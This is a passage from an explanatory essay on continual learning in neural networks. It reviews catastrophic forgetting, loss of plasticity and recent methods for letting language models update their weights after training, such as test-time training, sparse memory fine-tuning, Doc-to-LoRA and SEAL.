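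The order of training causes the forgetting here, not a lack of capacity, since the weights (0, 1) solve both A and B. Training on B did not reach those weights because the loss for B does not measure performance on A. If the trainer alternates between the tasks, the weights after each round are (0, 0.5), (0, 0.75), (0, 0.875) and so on, approaching (0, 1).

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. They taught a network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it soon lost the ability to add one. A child who learned arithmetic in the same order would still be able to do both.

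### Three classic remedies and what they cost

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) divides the traditional remedies into three types: replaying old data, protecting important weights and adding new ones.

Replay mixes old examples in with the new, as going back and forth did in the small network. It is the most dependable remedy for forgetting, and the brain may do something similar during sleep. But replay requires storage for the old data and computation to train on it again. A network that gave equal time to every task would, while learning its hundredth, spend 99% of its time on the earlier ones. In practice, a smaller share is often enough.

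The best-known way to protect weights is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

$$L = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

Here $w_i^*$ is the value of a weight after task A, $F_i$ measures how much that weight matters for A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the small network, both weights matter equally for A. With $F_i$ and $\lambda$ set to 1, training on B ends at (0.25, 0.5), and the network is wrong by 0.25 on each task. Training misses the perfect solution because the penalty holds each weight near its old value, even though any two weights that add up to 1 solve task A. The method has to store an old value and an importance for every weight, and the network becomes harder to change as the number of protected tasks grows. Kirkpatrick's program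 learned ten Atari games in sequence, but did not play them as well as ten separate networks.

A developer can instead freeze the old weights and add new ones. In the example, an extra weight of −0.5 on the first input solves task B and leaves the old weights (0.5, 0.5) unchanged. But the extra weight would spoil performance on task A unless something switched it off, so the system has to identify the current task. The network also grows with every task. LoRA, the fine-tuning method that Han and McClelland used, works this way. Transformer likens the added weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

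### When a network can no longer learn

A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, even if it retains everything it learned before. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* with a long series of tasks made from ImageNet photographs. For each task, the same network was trained on 1,200 pictures to tell a new pair of categories apart, such as cats and houses, and then tested on 200 other pictures. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so falling scores would mean that the network had become worse at learning.

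The networks scored up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers and scores about 77%. The same pattern appeared across many network designs and settings.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time while it kept practising the earlier ones. At first it did better than a fresh network trained on the same objects. After 40 kinds it began to do worse, and by the end it was 5% behind. In a third experiment, a simulated four-legged robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed. Developers also use the robot's learning algorithm, PPO, to train language models on human preferences.

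Inside these networks, many units had become inactive, the others had become more alike, and the weights had usually kept growing. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the sum of its inputs is negative. If the sum becomes negative for every example, the unit's gradient is also zero, so gradient descent can't make it active again. Large weights also slow learning, because a step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by a tenth but a weight of 10 by only a thousandth.

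Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps ordinary backpropagation and adds a few steps after each update.

1. Update a score $u$ for how much each unit contributes, where $h$ is the unit's output and $w_k$ are its outgoing weights: $u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$.
2. From time to time, pick the unit with the lowest score and give it new random incoming weights.
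3. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb the network's answers.
4. Protect the new unit from another reset until it has had time to become useful.

The method rarely resets units, replacing about one every 200 updates in a layer of 512. It did best on the long ImageNet series and entirely removed the loss of plasticity in the experiment with 100 kinds of object. The team's earlier preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), also reports that the method was much less sensitive to its settings than rival methods.

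Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent alone is not enough for lasting learning, which also needs a source of randomness. Their results only partly support this. On the ImageNet series, weight decay, which adds no randomness, kept a network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It worked less well for the walking robot, where it made the weights too small for the robot to settle on good behaviour. Both remedies still use backpropagation, and the researchers write that loss of plasticity is not inherent in deep networks.

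### Loss of plasticity in language models

These were small networks by current standards. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same decline in GPT-style transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

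At first, practice in other languages made most of the models better at learning Vietnamese. Later it made all of them worse. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The researchers fitted a formula to its onset:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{\,0.83}$$

$P$ is the number of weights, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins. With the unrounded exponent of 0.8269, the formula predicts that the decline begins after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This roughly agrees with Jacob Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that models with 1 billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but saw no consistent sign of this at 7 billion weights.

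Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8 but does not prevent it. But for a model with a trillion weights, the formula puts the decline at about 540 trillion tokens, which is probably more than the training runs discussed earlier use. That figure is a large extrapolation, because such a model would be 3,000 times as large as the largest one tested. The effect was also relatively small in the tested models.

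Three small models that trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages also lost plasticity, so abrupt changes of language weren't the only cause, if they were a cause at all. The diagnosis from the earlier networks didn't fully fit the transformers either. The average weight in one model shrank while its learning got worse, and the share of inactive units didn't grow in a model whose decline was among the most severe. Resetting inactive units might therefore help less in a transformer than it did in image networks, but the study didn't test this.

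### How much language models forget

Even a short round of fine-tuning can badly damage a model's general abilities. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen models on single tasks, such as writing headlines or simplifying a text, with 1,000 examples of each. They used LoRA, and the number of weights they trained was less than 0.5% of the number in the model. They then repeated six tests of general ability, including common sense, programming and following instructions.

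The average score fell by 9.3 points for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights, and by 20.9 points for the largest, which has 14 billion. After fine-tuning on headlines or a similar task, the largest model scored slightly lower than the smallest had before any fine-tuning.

Two additions removed most of the damage. One was replay, using public web text in place of the model's unreleased training data. The other was a penalty for answering differently from the original model. The figures below are in points, averaged over the four models, and "replay" means one old text for each new example.

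| Training | General ability lost | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| With replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| With a moderate penalty | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| With replay and a weak penalty | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| With replay and a moderate penalty | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Commercial training seems to do less harm than this ordinary fine-tuning. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models with the earlier versions they were trained from. They counted the questions that each model answered correctly before the extra training but incorrectly afterwards, because an average can hide such losses. For example, a model that forgets one president and learns another keeps the same score. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate and was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance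 in mathematics and logic often improved.

Some of what looked like forgetting was a failure to follow the format of the test. One group of models trained on programming wrote out a number when the answer should have been a letter, or put the answer inside code. The knowledge was probably still there. The same may be true of some of the losses that Riemer and colleagues measured, since one of their six tests measures how well a model follows instructions.

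Larger models usually forgot less in Harmon and colleagues' comparison but more in Riemer and colleagues' experiments. The training data may explain part of the difference, because commercial training covers many subjects and the experiments covered one at a time. The learning rate may also contribute, because Riemer and colleagues chose theirs in trials with a model of 3 billion weights and used it for every size, although larger networks often need lower rates. So larger size probably reduces forgetting when the training suits the model, but careless fine-tuning can still make a large model forget.

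### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

The choice of training examples also matters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a language model with 3 billion weights mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Some copies learned by imitating given answers, and others by reinforcement learning on their own answers. When the copies were equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained by imitation had lost a good deal. A robot-control model behaved the same way.

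The researchers could predict forgetting from how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's answers. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of an answer $y$ before and after training. One of their experiments used a small network that had to name any even digit when it saw an even one. Suppose it sees a 4 and starts with a probability of 60% for "4", 20% for "8" and 20% for some odd digit. If training rewards any even answer, the network may end up at 74%, 25% and 1%, a divergence of 0.43. If the given answer is always "8", it may end up at 1%, 98% and 1%. That is just as correct, but the divergence is 2.74.

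In the small network, this measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34–58%. In the language model, the divergence accounted for 71%. The two-weight example may help explain why changes in answers predict forgetting better than changes in weights. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) changes both weights a lot but doesn't change the answer to task A.

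When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network to imitate correct labels chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. A network can therefore learn by either method without much forgetting, if the training examples stay close to what it would already output.

Other results are mixed. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in large robot models that learned one task after another by reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning disturbed a model's internal circuits less than imitation did, but took longer to teach the new task. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting in commercial models after reinforcement learning and after imitation. Reinforcement learning can also only strengthen answers that a model already sometimes gives,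 so a model starting a job is unlikely to learn a new customer's name by trial and error.

### Replay without stored data, and the limits of capacity

A language model can write its own examples for review, because it can produce text like the text it learned from. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on four tasks with numbers, such as adding and sorting. Under ordinary training, learning each new task made the model forget the earlier ones. When it first wrote examples of the old tasks and then practised them alongside the new one, it forgot nothing. The method also worked for Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 1 billion weights, which learned a language for designing computer chips with almost no loss of general knowledge. Riemer and colleagues had also tried self-written examples, but found them too repetitive to help much. Prompting may explain the difference. Marek and colleagues gave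 the model no instructions, only the marker that opens a document, and it produced varied text, from medical abstracts to computer code.

Other experiments by Marek and colleagues show that a model can run out of room, which qualifies the lesson of the two-weight network. Language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight. The researchers trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, until it was nearly full. It could then improve its Spanish only by losing English, whatever the method. A similar model that had seen 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish and kept its English. If Patel's estimates of their size and data are right, the largest models are much closer to this second model. Small models trained for a very long time are closer to the nearly full one.

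### Whether new facts take hold

An employee has to use what she has just learned as well as remember it. Suppose a model learns that a town has closed its only bridge. If the model can use that fact, it should also expect longer drives to work and fewer customers for the shops on the far bank.

In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply language models hold facts that researchers have implanted in them. They checked whether a model used the fact in reasoning several steps removed from it, whether it stood by the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled that for things it had learned in pretraining. Directly editing selected weights mostly failed. Fine-tuning the model on many documents that took the fact for granted, written by another language model, was more laborious but often succeeded. Even with this method, facts that contradicted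 basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

Most of what a new employee learns doesn't contradict anything she knows, so the method should work for ordinary updates. The method shows that gradient descent can put a usable fact into the weights of a model that has already been trained. But it takes a large set of documents to teach the model what a colleague could tell the employee in one sentence, so sample efficiency is still a problem.

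### Wrong problems or a wrong learning rule

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), Andrew Lampinen argues that the field spent years on the wrong problems. Researchers mostly studied small networks on long series of tasks, he writes, but large pretrained models suffer much less from forgetting and loss of plasticity. His main evidence is that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage ruined what the model had learned before. He adds that a network that fails an old task often still holds the relevant information in its earlier layers, so retraining the output layers restores the skill.

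Lampinen thinks language models lack cumulative learning. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the old ones better because of it. Language models have been trained on an enormous number of tasks but still don't learn a new field as efficiently as that experience should allow. Lampinen thinks combining existing tools may be enough, with the model taking notes, looking them up and later training on them. Or developers may have to remove a sharp boundary that the brain doesn't have, between what a model learns from its input and what it learns in its weights.

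Richard Sutton, a co-author of the plasticity study, blames the learning rule. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of his interview, he regards catastrophic forgetting as "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments don't establish that, because they measured plasticity, not forgetting. They tested each network on the current pair of pictures or let it keep practising the old material. The idea could be extended to forgetting, though. In 2024 Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood, another co-author of the study, published a method that aims to prevent both forgetting and loss of plasticity by making smaller changes to the useful parts of a network and larger random ones to the rest.

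Lampinen has the better case on forgetting. Replay and a penalty on changed answers nearly eliminate forgetting in language models without a new learning rule, as long as the model has enough capacity. His argument from the stages of training is weaker than it looks, because people plan those stages, blend the data and discard runs that go wrong. A handful of stages supervised by people is also little evidence about an assistant that updates itself every night for ten years. Sutton's worry remains open on that timescale, and the slow decline in the multilingual models gives it some support.

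Training a large pretrained model on thousands of tasks in sequence, with replay, could help tell the two views apart. Lampinen would expect the model to keep its skills but learn the last tasks hardly faster than the first. Sutton would expect it to learn the last tasks more slowly than the first if it used ordinary backpropagation. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues ruled out a systematic study of this kind on large language models because a single training run would have cost millions of dollars.

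## Tests of learning methods designed to close the gap

Replay and a penalty on changed answers make it safer to retrain a model, but an engineer still has to choose the data and start the training. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to remove the need for an engineer to do this. Some of their models change their own weights while they process text, some turn a new document into a weight change in under a second, and some generate their own training material.

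### Weights that change while a model reads

A standard transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so each token costs more to process as the input grows. It could instead store what it has read in its weights. *Titans* (2025), from researchers at Google, adds a small memory network $M$ to a transformer whose attention covers only recent text. From each piece of text, the model computes a key $k_t$, which works like a label, and a value $v_t$, which is the content to recall. A step of gradient descent then trains the memory to produce the value from the key, by reducing the error

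$$\ell_t = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

Titans changes its memory a lot when it reads surprising text, which produces a large error, and hardly at all when the text is predictable. It handled inputs of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and vague design choices made the results difficult to reproduce. In its simpler reimplementation, the memory module improved on attention alone, but the whole model did not always beat established ones.

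The memory in Titans learns by matching keys to values, which is only indirectly related to predicting text. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) had the model learn by predicting text instead.

1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
2. It takes one step of gradient descent on the average loss of those predictions.
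3. It reads the next 1,000 tokens with the changed weights.

In symbols, the weights after batch $i$ are

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

where $\ell_i$ is the average loss on the batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A text of 128,000 tokens changes the weights about 128 times. Attention covers the last 8,000 tokens, so the model still sees recent passages word for word. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each has an unchanging partner that protects what the model learned in pretraining.

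An ordinary model gains little from this, because its training didn't prepare its weights for further changes. Tandon and colleagues therefore chose the starting weights $W_0$ to make the loss low while the updates are running:

$$\min_{W_0}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

To train the starting weights $W_0$ for later updates, the computer has to work out how a small change in $W_0$ would affect every update. In a small test of networks without attention, updates barely helped a network with ordinary starting weights, but a network trained for updating nearly matched a transformer with full attention.

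The main test compared the method with six other designs, using models with 3 billion weights trained on 164 billion tokens. On books, the method predicted text slightly better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens. Two popular designs with a fixed-size memory, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, did worse by comparison as the texts got longer. At 128,000 tokens, the method also processed text 2.7 times faster than full attention.

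Most of the method's lead over full attention came from the early part of each text. Some of it appeared before the first update, so that part can't come from learning during reading. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights do better because they only have to suit the next stretch of text, not all of it. The updates still matter, because the same design without them did worst of all at 128,000 tokens.

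The method almost never recalls exact details from before the last 8,000 tokens. In one test, the model had to find a pass-key hidden in a long text.

| Length of text (tokens) | Share of the text that attention still covers | Full attention | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 13% |
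| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 6% |

The model's score almost exactly matches the chance that the pass-key lies within the last 8,000 tokens, so the weight updates apparently stored nothing about it. Tandon and colleagues compare this to a student who forgets a lecturer's first word but keeps the intuition. That is a reasonable defence, but an employee also has to remember details such as account numbers, so a system like this would need to keep notes too.

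Training takes 3.4 times as long as with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, and developers do most pretraining on short texts. The model also starts again from $W_0$ with each new text, so it doesn't build up knowledge from one text to the next.

### Parts of a network that learn at different speeds

The brain seems to avoid such a reset by passing some memories from a fast store, the hippocampus, to the slower neocortex. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, extends this idea from two speeds to many. In its "continuum memory system", each token passes through a chain of layers, but each layer updates its weights on its own schedule.

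Suppose one layer changes every 1,000 tokens, another every 100,000 and a third every 10 million. If a user who normally writes in English spends an afternoon writing in French, the fastest layer adapts to French within a page or two. The slowest layer may not change that day, and its knowledge of English is still intact when the user goes back to English. A pattern that continues for months would gradually change the slowest layer too.

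Behrouz and colleagues also treat the learning rule as a kind of memory. Many versions of gradient descent keep a running average of past gradients, called momentum, which stores information about recent examples. They propose a rule that keeps several such averages over different lengths of time. Their model Hope combines the layered memory with a version of Titans that can modify its own updates. The main language tests used models with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. *Nested Learning* reports that Hope improved continual learning and reasoning over long inputs, and remained competitive as a general language model.

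This is the most direct attempt to improve the learning rule, though the new rules still rely on gradients. The main evidence comes from Hope's inventors, and Hope builds on Titans, which other researchers found hard to reproduce. *Nested Learning* describes forgetting as a natural result of compressing experience into a limited network. The nearly full model that could improve its Spanish only by losing English fits that description. Updating parts of a network at different speeds can protect old knowledge for longer, but it doesn't increase the network's capacity.

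### Changing a few memory slots for each document

Another way to protect old knowledge is to change very few weights at a time. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried this at Meta with a model of 1.3 billion weights. They replaced one of its middle layers with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both made of trainable weights. For each token, the model looks up the 128 slots whose keys match best and combines their values.

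Suppose the model receives a council notice about the closure of a town's only bridge. It would learn the notice in five steps.

1. A language model rewrites the notice in many different ways, to fill a batch of 64 passages.
2. The main model reads the batch and counts how often it uses each slot, which may take about 4 million lookups in all.
3. It scores every slot. Slots that matter for this notice but rarely for other text get the highest scores.
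4. It takes a step of gradient descent that changes only the values in the 10,000 highest-scoring slots. The other 99% of the slots, all the keys and all the other layers stay the same.
5. It moves on to the next paragraph without keeping the notice.

The score in the third step comes from document search:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \log\frac{1{,}000 + 1}{b(i) + 1}$$

$c(i)$ is the number of times the model used slot $i$ on this batch. The researchers ran 1,000 batches of ordinary web text through the model beforehand, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that used the slot. Suppose a slot that helps with grammar accounts for 4,000 of the 4 million lookups and was used in all 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.001 × log 1 = 0. Another slot accounts for 400 lookups but was used in only 9 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.0001 × log 100.1, or about 0.0005,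 so the method updates this slot and leaves the grammar slot unchanged.

If someone later asks whether the bridge is open, the question should activate some of the changed slots. Lin and colleagues found that a fact typically involves 100 to 500 slots, and that changing as few as 25 was sometimes enough for the model to answer correctly.

In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its score on a separate set of general questions then fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, which trains only added weights. It fell by only 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, and the model learned the new facts at least as well.

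Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with replay, which greatly reduces forgetting in other experiments. They argue that replay becomes impractical as a model gains experience. Their own method requires a model built with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to add such layers to an already trained model. It reports minimal forgetting with this method, whereas full fine-tuning made the model much worse at school mathematics problems.

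### Turning a document into weights in one pass

Even a small update by gradient descent takes time, and the bridge notice needed dozens of rewritten copies. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Tokyo research company Sakana AI, trained a second network to produce the weight change directly.

Their method speeds up an older one called context distillation. A developer gives a model a document, asks many questions about it and records the answers. The developer then fine-tunes a copy of the model to give the same answers without the document. This works, but it requires a separate round of training for every document. Charakorn and colleagues trained a network called a hypernetwork on many documents to predict the weight change that this process would produce:

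$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\ \|\ p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the document, $x$ is a question and $y$ is an answer. The hypernetwork $H_\phi$ turns the document into a change to the model's weights $\theta$. Training adjusts only the hypernetwork, until the changed model gives the same answers without the document as the original model gives with it.

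The hypernetwork generates the weight change in the compact form used in LoRA. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights, it generates two narrow tables of 8,000 numbers each. Multiplying the tables together gives the full change.

Charakorn and colleagues tested a hypernetwork with 309 million weights that changes the weights of a 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the changed model reached 82.5% of the score that the original model gets with the passage in its input. The original model did about as well as the changed one when the passage in its input was shortened to 40% of its length. The hypernetwork produced the weight change in less than a second.

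The method also saves memory. Gemma needs more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer a question with a 128,000-token text in its input, but less than 50 megabytes if the text is in its weights. In a simpler test, the model recalled a four-digit number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the hypernetwork had trained for this test on texts of at most 256 tokens.

Researchers had previously tried such hypernetworks only on models with up to 14 billion weights. In October 2026, Devine, Ryan and colleagues applied the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion (*Internalizer*). They first trained most of the hypernetwork on five small models, then adapted it to the large one in about three days on 64 graphics chips.

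The researchers tested whether DeepSeek could reproduce documents it had not seen before. At each step, they gave it the correct words so far and asked for the next token. Without help, DeepSeek chose correctly 63.4% of the time, because much of any text is predictable. With the weight change, it reached 84.9% on documents of up to 4,096 tokens, which removed more than half of the errors but was still far from perfect recall. If errors were independent, it would get all 20 tokens of a short sentence right only about 4% of the time.

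The benefit almost vanished at 8,192 tokens, twice the length of the longest text used to train the hypernetwork. At 16,384 tokens, the model did much worse than with no weight change. Finding one number in a long text is evidently much easier than storing all of it. Devine and colleagues did not test whether the model could answer questions or reason with the stored text. They cite LatentSkill, another system from 2026, which turned written instructions for AI agents into weights. A model using those weights outperformed the same model with the instructions in its input, though the model had only 8 billion weights.

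Once trained, a hypernetwork can turn a document into a change to a model's weights without gradient descent, which makes it hard to argue that neural networks can only learn by slow, repeated corrections. But it produces a separate change for each document, whereas an employee combines what she reads into one body of knowledge. After a year of work, the system would still need to combine these changes or choose the right one for each question.

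### Models that write their own lessons

Students often learn by rewriting their notes. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what followed from new facts, using prompts they designed. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get better at writing such material. Their method, SEAL, repeats four steps.

1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of statements that follow from it.
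2. The researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write statements like those that produced the best copy.

The researchers used Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD. They tested copies of the model after fine-tuning on one passage and after fine-tuning on 200 passages together.

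| Material for fine-tuning | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before step 4 | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, after two rounds of SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning on the passage alone barely helped, although the model easily understood the same passage when it was in the input. This is a clear example of poor sample efficiency. SEAL's improvement came from changing the data rather than the learning rule. SEAL learned to write more detailed statements, so longer material may explain some of its success. But when the researchers asked for longer statements from the start, two rounds of training still helped by a similar amount.

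Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on ARC puzzles with a model with 1 billion weights, which chose how to fine-tune itself, such as what learning rate to use and whether to add rotated copies of the example grids. It succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts on eight new puzzles, compared with 8 of 40 before it had practised making these choices. But the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and it solved all of them with settings chosen by people. The test shows that a model can learn to manage its own fine-tuning, but not that it can then solve harder problems.

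When SEAL learned one passage after another, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. The researchers had not added any protection against forgetting, so replay or sparse updates might help. SEAL requires a lot of computation, because the researchers must fine-tune and test a whole model to judge each set of statements, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five sets per passage would take about four to six hours if the sets were judged one at a time. SEAL also needs questions with known answers, which a new employee's documents rarely include.

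### What these methods change and how far researchers have tested them

Each method alters a different part of the learning function.

| Method | What it changes | Version of the claim it addresses | Weights in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test-time training | Starting weights, and when learning happens | Deployment | 3 billion |
| Hope | Architecture and learning rule | Learning rule and deployment | 1.3 billion |
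| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Architecture, and which weights can change | Deployment | 1.3 billion |
| Doc-to-LoRA | The learning rule after release | Data and deployment | 2 billion |
| SEAL | The training data | Data and deployment | 7 billion |

Patel estimates that the largest models have about 5 trillion weights. Even the model that Devine and colleagues used is about 18 times smaller, and most of the others are more than a thousand times smaller. There are also few independent checks. The reimplementation of Titans only partly confirmed its results. Devine and colleagues borrowed the basic design of Doc-to-LoRA, so their results support the approach, but they used a different training objective and test.

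Most of these experiments also measure how well a model predicts or recalls text. By the standard of the essay *Continual Learning*, a robot that can recite its watering log has not yet learned to care for plants. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that searching a database is the natural way to handle facts today. They want models that get better at programming with experience, but they did not test this. None of the experiments followed a model through months of varied work, so they don't show whether it would build up skill.

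These tests show that models can change their weights during use and keep most of what they knew, so the technology does not require learning to stop when training ends. The methods often shift computation to an earlier stage, such as a long search for good starting weights or training a hypernetwork on a huge number of documents. Evolution may have done similar preparation for human learning.

### A learner that decides when and how to learn

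In all of these methods, people still decide most of what the model learns from and when. End-to-end test-time training updates the weights after every 1,000 tokens, whether the text is a safety manual or spam. Dupoux and colleagues propose a system that would make these decisions itself. It has three parts, which they call System A, System B and System M.

System A learns by observation, like a network that predicts the next video frame. System B learns by acting and receiving rewards. System A can give System B a simplified description of the world and a world model for planning. It can also supply a curiosity reward when its predictions fail. System B can collect better data for System A, for example by turning an object over to see its back.

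System M is the controller. It receives simple signals, such as surprise, uncertainty, pain or the presence of a face, and uses them to connect and disconnect the other parts. It doesn't process images or movements itself. With such a system, a toddler who watches her brother open a box might learn to copy him as follows.

1. A face and a surprising event lead System M to direct attention to the brother. System A learns from what he does, and a memory stores the episode.
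2. System M passes System A's predictions to System B, which tries to open the box. The toddler has to work out which of her own movements would have the same effect as his.
3. If she keeps failing, uncertainty stays high, and System M switches back to watching.
4. During sleep, System M cuts off the senses and muscles and replays the stored episodes so that both systems can learn from them.

Engineers today mostly avoid the difficulty in the second step by controlling robots remotely, so the training data already contain the right movements for the robot's body.

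Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M, the controller, should stay fixed throughout the learner's life, as if evolution had built it in. They admit that this may seem extreme, because people learn new ways of learning at school, but reply that a fixed controller could still direct attention to a teacher or let the other systems learn from imagined events.

The three parts depend on one another from the start, since System A needs useful data from System B, and System B needs a usable picture of the world from System A. To find a combination that works, the researchers suggest an outer loop modelled on evolution. A set of numbers $\phi$ plays the role of the genes and determines how each learner begins:

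$$A_0,\ B_0,\ M = \text{Init}(\phi)$$

During its simulated life, the learner updates Systems A and B through experience in an environment, while System M stays the same:

$$A_{i+1},\ B_{i+1} = \text{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \text{Env})$$

At the end of a lifetime, a fitness function scores the learner, and the outer loop adjusts $\phi$ to produce better learners. This resembles the search for good starting weights in end-to-end test-time training, except that the inner loop lasts a lifetime instead of one text.

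The proposal by Dupoux and colleagues would take a huge amount of computation, because a whole simulated life provides only one data point for the outer loop, and they expect to need millions of lives. If a simulated childhood lasted ten years and ran a thousand times faster than real time, it would take nearly four days, and a million would take 10,000 years of computer time. Thousands of computers could share the work, but each life would also involve training a large network. The researchers suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied and unpredictable.

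Dupoux and colleagues report no experiments and call their design a "blueprint". Some of its pieces work separately, such as curiosity rewards, replay and world-model agents in games. Three central ideas are untested: that one controller can manage all the forms of learning, that it can do so without learning anything itself, and that an outer loop can find all three systems together. There is also no evidence yet that the finished system would need less data than current ones. They write that fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are "probably decades away".

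They would judge such a system by comparing how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game, and how many hours of exposure each needs to learn a language. ARC-AGI-3 and BabyLM already come close to these tests. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a system can learn short games efficiently without this design, at least after enormous pretraining. The design could still be worthwhile if it reached the same result with far less data, or if it kept improving over years of experience.

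## What deployed systems do without human-like learning

Developers make up for a released model's fixed weights with long inputs, written notes, searchable files and frequent new models. If these substitutes work well enough, a system might match a capable adult at work without learning as people do.

The simplest substitute for human-like learning is a long input. Muse Ember, a small model that Meta announced in November 2026, accepts a million tokens, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). At Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour, an employee takes in about 80,000 words in a working week, so a million tokens would hold roughly nine weeks' worth. An agent (a model that works step by step with tools such as a terminal or browser) reaches the limit much faster, because every file it opens and every error message counts toward it. Models also tend to get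 worse as the input grows. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying this can happen when a company trains a model on short inputs and then offers it with long ones.

Many agents also keep notes in a file that they read at the start of each session. When the notes get too long to read in full, the agent can search them. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) describes such a system for a coding agent.

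1. After each task, the system stores a summary of the problem, the solution, the reasoning, the tools used and whether the attempt succeeded.
2. A separate model turns the summary into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
3. When a new task arrives, the system converts its description in the same way and finds the stored summaries that match best.
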